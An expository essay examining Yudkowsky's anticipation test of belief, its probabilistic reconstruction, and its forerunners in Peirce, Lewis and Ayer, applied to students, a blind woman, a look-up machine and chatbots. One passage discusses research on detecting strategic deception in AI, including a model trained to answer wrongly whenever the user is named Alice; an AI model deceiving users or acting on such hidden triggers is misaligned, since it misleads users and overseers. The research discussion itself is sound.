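# Anticipated experience as a criterion of belief, and whether correct words without it count as belief

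## The question, the cases and the terms

In the ordinary philosophical sense, to believe something is to take it to be true. What that involves is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave a demanding answer in a series of essays in 2007. He argued that a belief must affect what its holder expects to experience. This criterion is the anticipation test. If it is right, a person can give a correct answer without having any belief on the matter.

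In *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, Yudkowsky describes a physics teacher who shows the class a metal plate beside a radiator. The plate's far side feels warmer than its near side, and the teacher asks why. One student has no idea, but "I don't know" earns no credit, and all semester the teacher's explanations have been heat convection, heat conduction or radiant heat. So the student answers, "Eh, maybe because of heat conduction?" Heat conduction is a real process, which physicists describe with the diffusion equation, but the student expects nothing in particular of the plate. He could not say what a thermometer would show a little further along, and he has not noticed that conduction would ordinarily leave the near side warmer. Yudkowsky calls the answer "verbal behavior" and "not even a proper belief". Verbal behavior here means a sentence that someone says because it is expected or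 rewarded, whatever else he expects of the world.

Still, the student will probably give the same answer tomorrow, and he would reject "because of magnetism" if a classmate proposed it. What, if anything, does he believe?

Three other cases raise the same question. A woman blind from birth knows that bananas are yellow and can explain that a green one is not ripe yet, though no banana has ever looked yellow to her and none will. A chatbot, a computer program that converses in writing, can produce a competent paragraph about heat conduction and estimate the temperature along the plate if a user supplies the numbers, but it has never touched a warm plate. The third case is imaginary. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds intelligent conversations without working anything out, by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply.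 Millière and Buckner (2026) call this machine "Blockhead" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

### The terms

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, an example from Eric Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. One person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, another doubts it, and a third fears it.

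An assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case. Pagin and Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, note that a speaker normally makes an assertion by saying "There is beer in the fridge", but not by asking "Is there a beer in the fridge?" A speaker also doesn't assert every sentence she utters. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" but leaves open whether it is. The student's "Eh, maybe", with its question mark, is closer to a guess than to an assertion, and a guess is poor evidence of belief on any theory. The case is harder when the student has learned to leave out the "maybe".

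Belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as that there is a mug on the desk or that one has a head, and we think about very few of them at any given moment. A man who believes plaid ties are hideous still believes it while he sleeps. Philosophers call this a dispositional or standing belief, and they call a belief occurrent when the thought comes to mind.

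Suppose Ana believes that there is beer in the fridge. She expects to see it when she opens the door, and she infers that her guests did not finish it last night. When she wants a beer, she walks to the kitchen rather than the shop. Presumably, something in her head also stores the fact. In an ordinary adult, these features (guiding expectation, supporting inference, guiding choice and being stored) occur together so reliably that nobody has to ask which of them makes something a belief. The student, the blind woman, the chatbot and the look-up machine are interesting because they have, or seem to have, some of these features without the others.

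Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). It is usually measured by the highest price a person would pay, or on some versions ought to pay, for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. If she thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and the most she should pay for the ticket is 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $0 = $0.75. But high credence may not amount to belief. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as open. She can also believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

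Anticipation is the expectation of a particular experience, such as the next reading on a thermometer. It does not require equations. Yudkowsky allows that a student's image controls anticipation if the student merely pictures something flowing and therefore holds a match near the cooler side of the plate to find out where the heat goes. People ordinarily use the word "belief" much more broadly. Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is the belief that there is at least one church in Nice. An American who never leaves home may believe this and expect no experience of the church, except perhaps that he would see a steeple if he went.

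Understanding is the least settled of these terms; Millière and Buckner note that authors in different disciplines use the word differently. Roughly, a person understands a sentence to the extent that she can tell which situations would make it true and which would make it false. She can understand a sentence without believing it, as an astronomer fully understands the claim that the sun circles the earth. Understanding can also be partial. A small child can say "Daddy is a doctor" with little idea of what a doctor is. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggests that at some point on the way to an adult grasp the child "half" believes it: she can rule out some of the situations in which her father is not a doctor (he drives a bus) but not yet others (he is a nurse). Yudkowsky was in a similar position at nine, when he knew from popular books that light was waves and was proud of knowing it.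 He saw what a physicist meant by "wave" only years later, after thinking about the wave equation on and off for three days.

### Three questions about one student

"Does he really believe it?" can be a question about what makes any state a belief. On the anticipation test, the student has no belief about the plate, because nothing he expects depends on the phrase. A philosopher who ties belief to dispositions, or tendencies to act, infer or feel in certain ways under certain conditions, would consider more than his expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief mentions dispositions to assent to the sentence, to show surprise if it turns out false, to accept what follows from it and to rely on it in making plans. The student has a little of the first disposition and hardly any of the others, so this philosopher might say that he barely believes it, while Yudkowsky's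 answer is that he doesn't.

Whether a belief is worth keeping is a separate question from whether it counts as a belief. Philosophers have long asked what makes beliefs rational or justified; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Descartes's *Meditations* of 1641 as an example. A classmate might be convinced that metal always gets hottest at the end farthest from the fire, and expect to feel this whenever she picks up a poker. She would pass the anticipation test, but her belief would be false, and the first poker she picked up should correct it. The guesser's phrase may be better to keep, since conduction does move heat through metal and the word could lead him to the right chapter of a textbook. Yudkowsky grants that "heat conduction?" might be a first step, provided the student is not looking for a password.

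The popular name for the anticipation test, making beliefs "pay rent", blurs these two questions. A tenant who pays no rent is still a tenant, though the landlord may want him out. The slogan therefore implies that the student has a belief he should give up, whereas the remark about verbal behaviour implies that he never had one.

How an observer could detect a belief is a separate question. The teacher sees four words on a sheet of paper, and a student who can use the diffusion equation writes the same four. To tell the two students apart, she could let each of them measure a few points on the plate and then ask for the next reading. Observers can also miss a belief that someone holds. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had excellent reasons to show no sign of it, but he still believed it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*,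 also treat detection separately. They set aside which philosophical theory of belief is correct and ask whether an observer can infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's responses and use it to predict the others.

Some philosophers deliberately connect these questions. According to interpretationism, a system believes whatever the best rational interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it, so an ideal observer who had found that interpretation would have nothing more to learn about what the system believes. Normativists hold that a belief is by its nature defective if it is false, unjustified or at odds with the holder's other attitudes, so their definition of belief includes a standard for what makes a belief good. Both views have serious defenders, and both need to be argued for. Without such an argument, we cannot conclude that the student lacks a belief just because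 his phrase is useless to him, or that he has one just because an examiner could not catch him out.

### How a language model answers

Unlike the student and the blind woman, the chatbot needs a technical introduction, because some of the candidate answers depend on what goes on inside it.

Behind a chatbot is a language model, which is an artificial neural network: a very large arrangement of simple computing units, with a number, the weight, attached to each connection between them. The network does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. At each layer the network updates the list for a token with information from the tokens before it, so that the list for "sat" can come to carry the information that it was the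 cat that sat. From the final list the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", to use the example that Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, work through, it assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". In symbols, it computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. The software picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the network again. A paragraph about heat conduction comes out in this way, one token at a time.

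The weights get their values from training. In the first phase, pretraining, the network receives the beginning of an existing text and computes probabilities for the next token. An optimisation procedure compares these with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. For example, training on the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* raises the probability the network assigns to "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly but cannot be relied on to follow an instruction or hold a conversation.

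A second phase, posttraining, turns the predictor into a chatbot. Developers first train the model on sample requests paired with good replies, which teaches it the form of a conversation. They then train it on people's rankings of alternative replies, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. The most advanced models are also trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. This account of training does not settle whether the finished system believes anything, and Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the training objective that it only predicts tokens.

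Anyone looking for beliefs in a language model has to distinguish its weights from its activations. Training fixes the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text. If a user mentions that her cat's name is Miso, this changes the activations in that conversation but not the weights. Whatever enables the model to name the capital of France was in the weights before the conversation began. The distinction loosely resembles the one between standing and occurrent belief. Goldstein and Levinstein look for a model's representations of the world in its activations, and describe the weights as encoding what it has learned.

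It is also unclear what the believer would be. Goldstein and Levinstein ask about representation mainly in the language model, and about dispositions to act mainly in the chatbot built on it. Smolin and Wilder add two more candidates, the model within a single conversation and the model while it plays a particular character.

### Why it matters what a speaker believes

Outside philosophy, the question comes up wherever people talk about lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is with his cousins, but the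 man is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, even though his statement was true, because he believed it was false. The traditional definition of deception also depends on belief, since to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

If the guessing student has no belief about the plate, he therefore cannot lie about it, though he could still lie about himself by claiming to know the answer. By the same reasoning, a chatbot without beliefs never lies, however many falsehoods it produces. Some philosophers define deception more broadly. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver intentionally cause someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not himself believe. A man who has no opinion about a bridge's safety but persuades a woman that it is safe has deceived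 her if it is dangerous. This definition could cover a speaker with no belief on the subject, but applying it still requires knowing what the speaker does not believe and what he intends.

For AI systems, the difficulty is practical. Researchers want a detector that reveals when a system is strategically deceptive, meaning that it systematically tries to cause false beliefs in others to bring about some outcome. To test such a detector, they need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks these examples because the labels depend on claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They think such claims are hard to establish at best, and that for the models of the time there may have been no determinate fact to establish. One of their cases is a model trained to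 give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It may have no more of a plan to mislead Alice than an opossum has when it plays dead. In other cases, a prompt appears to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts what it said in another conversation may look like a lie but be honest.

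## How the anticipation test works

Yudkowsky meant his test for people to use on themselves. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), he describes the skill of noticing signs that you do or don't have a mental map of something. People who use the test need only a sentence they accept and some honesty about what follows from it.

To test a sentence she accepts, a person asks what she expects to see, hear or feel because it is true, and what she expects never to happen. If both answers are "nothing", she has what Yudkowsky calls a floating belief. It may be connected to other sentences she accepts, but not to any experience.

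His main example is an English student whose professor teaches that the famous writer Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional" author because his books exhibit "alienated resublimation". Alienated resublimation is explained only as a characteristic of retropositional authors. The student now has two sentences that support each other, and he will need both for the quiz, but they don't lead him to expect anything in particular when he opens one of Wilkinsen's novels. If someone asks what he expects to find there, "alienated resublimation" doesn't count as an answer, because it only repeats one of the two sentences.

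Asking what a belief forbids is a stricter test than asking what it fits, because almost any belief fits some experience. Vitalists held that a life force, *élan vital*, explains why living things are alive, and every living thing fits that claim. If a vitalist can't name anything he would be astonished to see, his belief permits everything. Yudkowsky treats phlogiston, the substance that supposedly caused fire, in the same way. In his deliberately simple model of an alchemist's mind, an arrow runs from "phlogiston" to the crackling campfire, but the alchemist draws the arrow only after he has seen the fire, and he would have drawn it to whatever the fire had done.

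The test can also show whether a dispute is only about words. Suppose a tree falls in a forest with nobody around to hear it. One man says it made a sound because the air vibrated, and another says it didn't because no brain processed any hearing. Yudkowsky asks whether they would expect the trunk to lie in different directions, a recorder left beside the tree to play back different things, or an electroencephalograph attached to any brain in the world to show different traces. They would not. Both beliefs have consequences for what one would experience, since vibrations would show up on the recorder and hearing on the brain scan. But the men expect the same results from both instruments and disagree only about how to use the word "sound".

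In the metal plate example, the student says "heat conduction" without using the idea to predict which side should be warmer. The teacher had turned the plate around before the class came in, so the side now facing away from the radiator had been next to it a few minutes earlier. The students guessed at air currents and strange metals, and nobody said that the result looked impossible. But if a plate has stood by a radiator for a while, conduction means that the near side can't be cooler than the far side. The student uses the phrase to explain why the near side feels cooler, and Yudkowsky objects in *Fake Explanations* (2007) that a phrase that can explain this can explain practically anything, so the student might as well say "magic". A physicist would measure the plate at several points, see that the readings did not fit a plate whose temperatures had settled, and conclude that someone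 had turned it around about two and a half minutes earlier.

### From a sentence to a clock

People have to hold beliefs about things they do not sense, such as the atoms in a brick, and their most exact expectations depend on those beliefs. Strictly speaking, people do not see the floor either, because light from the floor reaches the eye and the brain infers the floor. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the simpler view that a belief is just an expectation of some sensory experience.

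Suppose a woman stands on the roof of a tall building, next to a grandfather clock, and drops a bowling ball over the edge as the second hand reaches the 12. Where will the hand be when she hears the crash? To work this out she uses the belief that gravity accelerates falling things at 9.8 metres per second per second and the belief that the building is about 120 metres tall. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "verbal-ish, propositional", and thinks it no great exaggeration to describe them as sentences made of words. But they have a consequence that she can see. An object falling from rest covers a distance h = ½gt² in t seconds, so

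t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.95 seconds.

The sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so it takes another 0.35 seconds to reach the roof. She will hear the crash roughly 5.3 seconds after letting go, when the second hand has ticked five times and points to the 1. Yudkowsky leaves out the sound's travel time and gets the same numeral. Air resistance delays the crash a little further, but she will still hear it before the sixth tick.

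A man who thinks that gravity is 1.6 metres per second per second, which is about right for the Moon, calculates that the fall takes √150 ≈ 12.2 seconds, or 12.6 including the time the sound takes to reach him. He therefore expects to find the second hand two ticks past the 2. He still passes the test, because he can see from the clock that he is wrong. In *Belief as Attire* (2007), Yudkowsky gives his own example of a mistaken belief that controls anticipation: a parent who genuinely expects prayer to cure a sick baby.

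Someone who learned "9.8 metres per second per second" for an exam and can only recite it doesn't expect a dropped object to land at any particular tick of the clock. He might guess "a few seconds" because he has dropped things all his life, but he doesn't use the number to make that guess, since he would expect the same if he had memorised "1.6" instead.

An engineer who understands the figure 9.8 but doesn't know the building's height can't predict the clock tick on which a dropped object will land, and neither can someone who can only recite the figure. If both are told the height, only the engineer can work out the answer. A belief usually produces an expectation only when combined with other beliefs, so a person whose belief seems to predict nothing should check whether she is just missing a fact to combine with it.

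### The test in probabilities

Yudkowsky gives no formula for the test in these essays, but his talk of Bayesians and of scoring anticipations suggests one. The following is a reconstruction. A belief B constrains its holder's experience, given her background beliefs K, if there is some observation E for which

P(E | B, K) ≠ P(E | not-B, K).

The left side is the probability she gives to E supposing B is true, and the right side is the probability she gives to E supposing B is false. If the two are equal for every E, B floats.

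The inequality is also the condition for E to be evidence about B. By Bayes' theorem, when she observes E, her odds on B are multiplied by P(E | B, K) / P(E | not-B, K). If that factor is always 1, nothing she observes can make B more or less credible to her. Yudkowsky relied on this connection when a reader objected that he was reviving verificationism, an older doctrine that ties a statement's meaning to possible observations. He replied that he takes truth to be correspondence with reality, and that there are in principle many true beliefs for which he has no evidence. But he said that beliefs without empirical consequences could not be confirmed, so he could not tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones.

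Even a belief that only moves a probability from 0.500 to 0.501 satisfies the inequality. Measuring how much a belief contributes requires a way to score predictions, which Yudkowsky derives in an earlier essay, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. He compares probability to a lump of clay that a person must divide among the possible outcomes, so putting more on one leaves less for the others. Suppose a light flashes red 60% of the time and blue and green 20% each, and an experimenter pays her whatever she staked on the colour that comes up. If she divides a dollar honestly, at 60, 20 and 20 cents, she wins 44 cents on average. If she puts the whole dollar on red, she wins an average of 60 cents, so this payment rule rewards her for pretending to be certain.

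Yudkowsky wants a scoring rule under which a forecaster does best by reporting her real probabilities, and two predictions in a row earn the same total as a single prediction about the pair. Suppose she gives green a probability of 0.6 and then, once green has flashed, gives blue 0.25. Her probability for green followed by blue was 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the score for 0.15 must equal the score for 0.6 plus the score for 0.25. Logarithms turn products into sums, and he concludes that the score must be the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. In base 2, the score is measured in bits, and a probability of 1 scores 0, a half scores −1 and a quarter scores −2.

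The clock face has 60 positions for the second hand. A person with no idea when the crash will come gives each of them 1/60. The woman who has done the calculation might give 0.8 to the fifth tick and keep 0.2 in reserve, since she is unsure of the building's height. (For 0.8 to be an honest figure, she should be right about eight times in ten when she is this confident.) When the crash comes on the fifth tick, she scores log₂(0.8) ≈ −0.3 and the person with no idea scores log₂(1/60) ≈ −5.9. The difference is

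log₂(0.8 ÷ 1/60) = log₂(48) ≈ 5.6 bits.

The man who believes in lunar gravity does worse than either. If he gives 0.8 to the twelfth tick and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining 59 positions, the fifth tick gets about 0.0034 and he scores −8.2, which is 2.3 bits worse than if he had known nothing. His belief still passes the test, which requires only that a belief change what its holder expects.

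The score also explains why *Fake Explanations* calls the student's answer a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly someone spreads probability across the possible outcomes, and it is highest when he considers them all equally likely. If "heat conduction" fits a warm near side and a warm far side equally well, the student has in effect given each a probability of 0.5, and he scores −1 whichever side is warmer. Someone who understands conduction might give 0.95 to the near side being warmer. She scores −0.07 on an ordinary day and −4.3 on the day of the trick. The second score is far below the student's, but it gives her a reason to suspect that something is wrong with the set-up. The student has no such reason, because he treated both outcomes as equally likely.

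### Whose expectations?

The probabilities in the formula are the holder's own, so a sentence can float for one person and not for another. A commenter on the essay applied this to the English student, noting that Wilkinsen's label may well mean something to people who know the term, but a student who has learned only the sentence has a floating belief. In *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), where the label has become "post-utopian", Yudkowsky later suggested checking the professors by showing many of them, separately, new work by unknown writers. If they all classify it the same way, they must be detecting something on the page, even if none of them can define the word. If they don't, the professor may have learned the label as a student, by memorising what to say to his own professor.

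The blind woman passes this test. She expects a yellow banana to be softer and sweeter than a green one, so her probability for "soft" changes with the colour. The test requires some expected experience, which need not be of colour.

If someone asks the look-up machine where the second hand will be, it can return "On the 1", as long as its builders stored that reply. An interviewer who has only the answers to judge by could not tell it from the woman on the roof, though she can check what she herself expects. But the machine only looks up replies and assigns no probability to anything that might come next, so nothing could surprise it, and on Yudkowsky's test its answers are verbal behaviour. Whether the chatbot passes the test depends on what would count as an experience for a system that takes in text, which Yudkowsky did not have to settle in the 2007 essays.

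### The dragon in the garage

People can also expect the opposite of what they say. The astronomer Carl Sagan told a parable about a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. Visitors ask to see it, and he says it is invisible. They could still test the claim by listening for breathing, looking for footprints or measuring a fall in the oxygen. But the man says that the dragon makes no noise and doesn't breathe. When they propose to throw flour into the air to reveal its outline, he says that flour passes through it.

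Sagan used the story to show how a poor hypothesis escapes refutation. In *Belief in Belief* (2007), Yudkowsky focuses more on the timing of the excuses, each of which the man makes before anyone has done the experiment. He can do this only if he already knows how the experiment will come out, so somewhere in his mind he must have an accurate picture of a garage with no dragon in it.

The man's problem differs from that of the English student, who has no idea what a retropositional novel would be like, because anyone can say what a dragon in a garage would be like. Yudkowsky explains the man using the term "belief in belief", from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Breaking the Spell* (2006). When something is hard to believe, it is often much easier to believe that one ought to believe it. A child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus may still think he is supposed to believe, and try to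 suppress his doubts. Such a person can hardly admit this to himself, because he thinks the virtue lies in believing, not in wishing to believe.

Yudkowsky thinks Dennett's account makes all this too explicit. The man with the dragon probably never tells himself that it would be good to believe in it. He just flinches from admitting that there is no dragon, perhaps because he fears ridicule or sees himself as its discoverer. He can also expect an empty garage without putting that expectation into words. People open garage doors all the time expecting no dragon, without ever thinking the sentence "there is no dragon in my garage". Yudkowsky therefore wants "belief" to cover unspoken expectations as well as sentences.

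The excuses are good evidence of what the man expects the flour to do, but weaker evidence that he merely believes in believing. A sincere neighbour might have thrown flour around his own garage last week, been baffled when it settled evenly on the floor, and concluded that his dragon must be permeable to flour. He too could warn visitors in advance, but unlike the first man, he once expected an outline and was surprised. If he goes on revising his dragon in this way, his belief will eventually float, making no difference to anything he expects. Yudkowsky mentions a more direct sign. Someone who believes in the dragon, as well as in the value of believing, will risk a prediction and may even agree to give up the dragon if the prediction fails.

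### Comfort and good company

One objection to the anticipation test is that a belief can be useful in ways other than prediction. It can console its holder, give her the confidence to attempt something difficult, or make her popular. The economist Robin Hanson develops the social part of this idea in *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*. Clothes have practical uses, but they also show which groups we belong to and how much money we have. Hanson argues that beliefs likewise inform our choices, but because other people see them and react to them, we can also use them to display loyalty, independence or status. One of his examples is the belief that the local sports team will do well.

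Yudkowsky accepts much of this. In *Belief as Attire*, whose title comes from Hanson's comparison of beliefs to clothes, he grants that people can be passionate about their group's beliefs and will even die for the group. He denies only that beliefs worn like clothes are beliefs in the proper sense.

With the reconstructed formula, he can answer the objection precisely. Suppose a fan announces that the team will win on Saturday, and other fans buy him a drink. The drink is a real experience, and he may well have expected it. But he gets it for what he said, so if his announcement is included in the background K, the drink is equally probable given a win and given a defeat. His expectation of the drink therefore does not depend on a win. A hypocrite who privately expects a defeat could get the same drink, which suggests that the reward is for professing the belief, although a sincere fan is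 presumably more convincing.

Comfort is a harder case, because people can take comfort in a belief they hold privately. But the comfort often comes from an expectation. A widow who believes she will meet her husband again is comforted by the meeting she expects, so her belief passes the test whether or not it is true. Yudkowsky suspects that professing a religion without anticipation is a poor substitute, and that people who have stopped expecting their religion to be true work hard to convince themselves they are still passionate. He admits he is no expert on this and offers no data. If some people do take comfort in sentences that lead them to expect nothing, those beliefs still count as floating under the test.

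The objection does have force against the advice to "evict" floating beliefs. A floating belief that keeps a family together or gets someone through an illness is worth something to its holder, and the advice follows only if accurate expectation matters more to her. One answer is that a person who chooses beliefs for their benefits must predict those benefits. She needs beliefs that control anticipation to know what will console her and how her friends will react. This is true, but it shows only that she needs some beliefs of that kind, and she could still keep a few floating ones for comfort.

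Floating sentences may also be useful for learning. Jeff Kaufman, in *The Value of Learning Names* (2010), disagreed with *Fake Explanations* and saw value in teaching children that things fall "because of gravity" and that magnets stick to the fridge "because of magnetism". A reader of the essay on paying rent had similarly argued that if a professor says a composer favours the Aeolian mode, a student who cannot yet imagine the sound can remember the sentence and think about it later. This is a fair reason to keep the sentence for now, if someone can eventually teach her to hear the mode. The same reason does not apply to the English student if his professor knows no more about resublimation than he does.

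### Is a floating belief a belief?

Yudkowsky is inconsistent about whether correct words without anticipation count as belief. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* he says flatly that the physics student does not have a belief. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* he introduces the sentence about Wilkinsen as "The belief, if you can call it that", but a few lines later he says that the student has two connected beliefs. His closing advice to discard any belief that stops producing anticipations also treats it as a belief. *Belief as Attire* divides beliefs into "proper" and "improper" ones, then adds that the improper ones are arguably "not belief at all". In *Belief in Belief* he mocks philosophers who ask whether the man who claims to have a dragon really believes in it, as if a brain could hold only one belief at a time. He says that there are different types of belief and that the man has two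 that conflict.

The most generous of these remarks is also the easiest to defend. If "belief" covers several kinds of mental state, then Yudkowsky has picked out the kind that matters most to someone who wants to avoid surprises, and he can recommend it without denying that the others exist. The flat denial needs more support than he gives it. It looks plausible in his examples because the students use their sentences for little besides passing a quiz. A critic might instead have argued for twenty years that Wilkinsen is retropositional, drawn conclusions from it about other writers, and lost friends over it. If she still expects nothing in particular of the novels, her belief floats. But it would be odd to say that she has no belief about Wilkinsen, and Yudkowsky doesn't argue for that conclusion.

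By 2012 he had qualified the test. In *The Useful Idea of Truth* he still advises asking what experiences a belief implies, and calls the lack of any "an excellent hint" that the belief is floating, but he says this is "not a hard-and-fast rule". His exceptions were statements that seem plainly true or false even though nobody could ever observe the difference, such as a claim about a photon that has travelled too far ever to return.

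## Forerunners of the test and the objections it inherits

Philosophers tied belief and meaning to action or experience long before 2007, and several of them had trouble with cases like the photon. In *A defense of logical positivism (yes, really)* (2013), the essayist Scott Alexander groups together a rule of David Hume's, the logical positivists' criterion of meaning, and the anticipation test as readers apply it on LessWrong, the website that hosts Yudkowsky's essays. Hume's rule, the oldest of the three, dates from 1748. He advised readers to burn any volume of theology or metaphysics that contained neither reasoning about quantity or number nor experimental reasoning about matters of fact.

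Hume was judging the worth of books, much as Yudkowsky judges the worth of beliefs when he tells readers which ones to discard. Other tests of this kind assess whether a person believes a sentence, or whether the sentence means anything. An objection that defeats a test of meaning may not weaken a test of belief.

### From action to experience

The Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain proposed a test of belief in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859). In his example, a thirsty animal runs towards the glitter of a pool as hard as if it could already taste the water, although the glitter does nothing for its thirst. Bain held that believing is being ready to act in this way. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce later summed up Bain's view of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act", and called Bain the grandfather of pragmatism.

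The physics student shows that this needs a qualification. He is prepared to act on "heat conduction", since he writes it on the answer sheet. But he would write it whether or not he thought heat moved through the plate, because his marks depend on what the teacher wants to read. An action is evidence that someone believes a sentence only if he takes it because he expects it to work if the sentence is true. Reaching for an oven glove before lifting an iron pan can be evidence that someone believes iron conducts heat, but not if he does it only because pans have burned him before.

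Peirce began from the same idea in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He argued that a belief establishes a habit of acting, and that two beliefs which would lead to the same actions in all circumstances are one belief in different words. From this he derived a rule for finding what an idea means, which is to list the effects its object would have that could conceivably matter in practice. Our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the object. To call a thing hard, for example, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it.

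Peirce applied the rule to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that the wine at Mass becomes the blood of Christ while still looking, tasting and smelling like wine. He thought the idea of wine is an idea of such effects, so he called it "senseless jargon" to say that something with all the sensible effects of wine is really blood. If Catholics and Protestants agree about every sensible effect, "here or hereafter", they only imagine that they disagree about what is in the cup. Because the rule also counts effects in the hereafter, a Catholic who expects communion to change what happens to her after she dies does disagree with someone who doesn't.

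Peirce had more trouble with hardness. In 1878 he considered a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so that nothing ever presses on it. He said it would not be false to call the diamond soft, because without a test the question concerns only how we arrange our language. He withdrew this answer in 1905 because the diamond would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried, which he now counted as a fact about the diamond. A criterion that counts experiences people would have under other conditions admits far more than one that counts only the experiences they will have.

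C. I. Lewis, another American philosopher, gave these conditional expectations a standard form in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). His "terminating judgments" have the form "given a sensory cue S, if I do A, then I will experience E." For example, a woman sees what looks like a doorknob (S). If she closes her hand on it (A), she will feel something hard and round (E). A single try settles that judgment, but the sentence "There is a doorknob in front of her" implies countless others, about tapping it with a spoon or coming back tomorrow, so no number of tries can make the sentence certain. Lewis held that such judgments give the sentence its meaning. Yudkowsky's bowling ball example fits the same form: the second hand is on the 12 (S), she lets go of the ball (A), and she hears the crash when the hand is on the 1 (E).

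### Ayer's criterion and Church's proof

The logical positivists, whose movement grew out of the Vienna Circle of the 1920s, proposed an explicit test of meaning. According to *Logical positivism*, by the philosopher of science John Norton, the most extreme version held that a proposition had meaning only if it directly expressed experiences or could be deduced from them. This rules out "All metals conduct heat", since nobody can deduce a claim about all metals from the metal plates people have touched. Norton notes that Rudolf Carnap, one of the movement's central figures, had moved away from the severe early version within a decade.

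The British philosopher A. J. Ayer tried a weaker version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He required only that a sentence, together with some other premises, entail an observation sentence that those premises do not entail by themselves. An observation sentence reports something a person could observe, such as "This is white". Any sentence can meet this condition. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "This is white", which the premise alone does not entail.

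In the second edition, of 1946, Ayer therefore restricted the premises. His new definition has two parts:

1. A sentence is directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if, together with one or more observation sentences, it entails a further observation sentence that they do not entail alone.
2. A sentence is indirectly verifiable if, together with certain other premises, it entails a directly verifiable sentence that they do not entail alone. Each of these premises must be analytic (true by virtue of meaning), directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

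A sentence that is neither analytic nor verifiable in one of these ways has no literal meaning. The premise about the lazy Absolute and the white object no longer qualifies, so the earlier argument that relied on it fails.

The American logician Alonzo Church found a new one in a short review of 1949. Take three observation sentences, O₁, O₂ and O₃, none of which entails either of the others, and any sentence S whatever. Then build the compound

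C = (not-O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not-S).

If O₁ is true, the first half of C is false. So if C is also true, its second half must be true, and O₃ follows. O₁ alone does not entail O₃, so C is directly verifiable and may serve as a premise.

If S is true, the second half of C is false. S and C together therefore entail the observation sentence O₂. If C alone does not entail O₂, then S is indirectly verifiable.

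If C alone does entail O₂, each half of C must entail it, so not-S and O₃ together entail O₂. Since O₃ alone does not, not-S is directly verifiable.

So for any sentence S, either S or its negation passes. For example, let C be "Either the kettle is silent and the cat is on the chair, or the window is open and the Absolute is not lazy." If the kettle is whistling, C entails that the window is open, so C qualifies as a premise. Add "The Absolute is lazy", and it follows that the cat is on the chair. C alone entails nothing about the cat, so "The Absolute is lazy" is verifiable by Ayer's definition, although he had meant to exclude exactly this kind of sentence.

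Later philosophers proposed further repairs. In his notebook entry *Logical Positivism*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists three faults that the successive versions had to avoid: being vague, rejecting everything interesting, and passing anything. He writes that the positivists, despite their combined talents, failed to avoid all three. Ayer himself told a television interviewer in the 1970s that nearly all of logical positivism had been false.

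The criterion was also hard to apply to itself, since it seems to be neither a tautology nor a report of experience. Ayer replied that it was a definition. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner later suggested that the positivists were really marking out the kind of speech that deserves respect, which would make their criterion a test of worth. But they presented it as an account of meaning, and their critics judged it as one.

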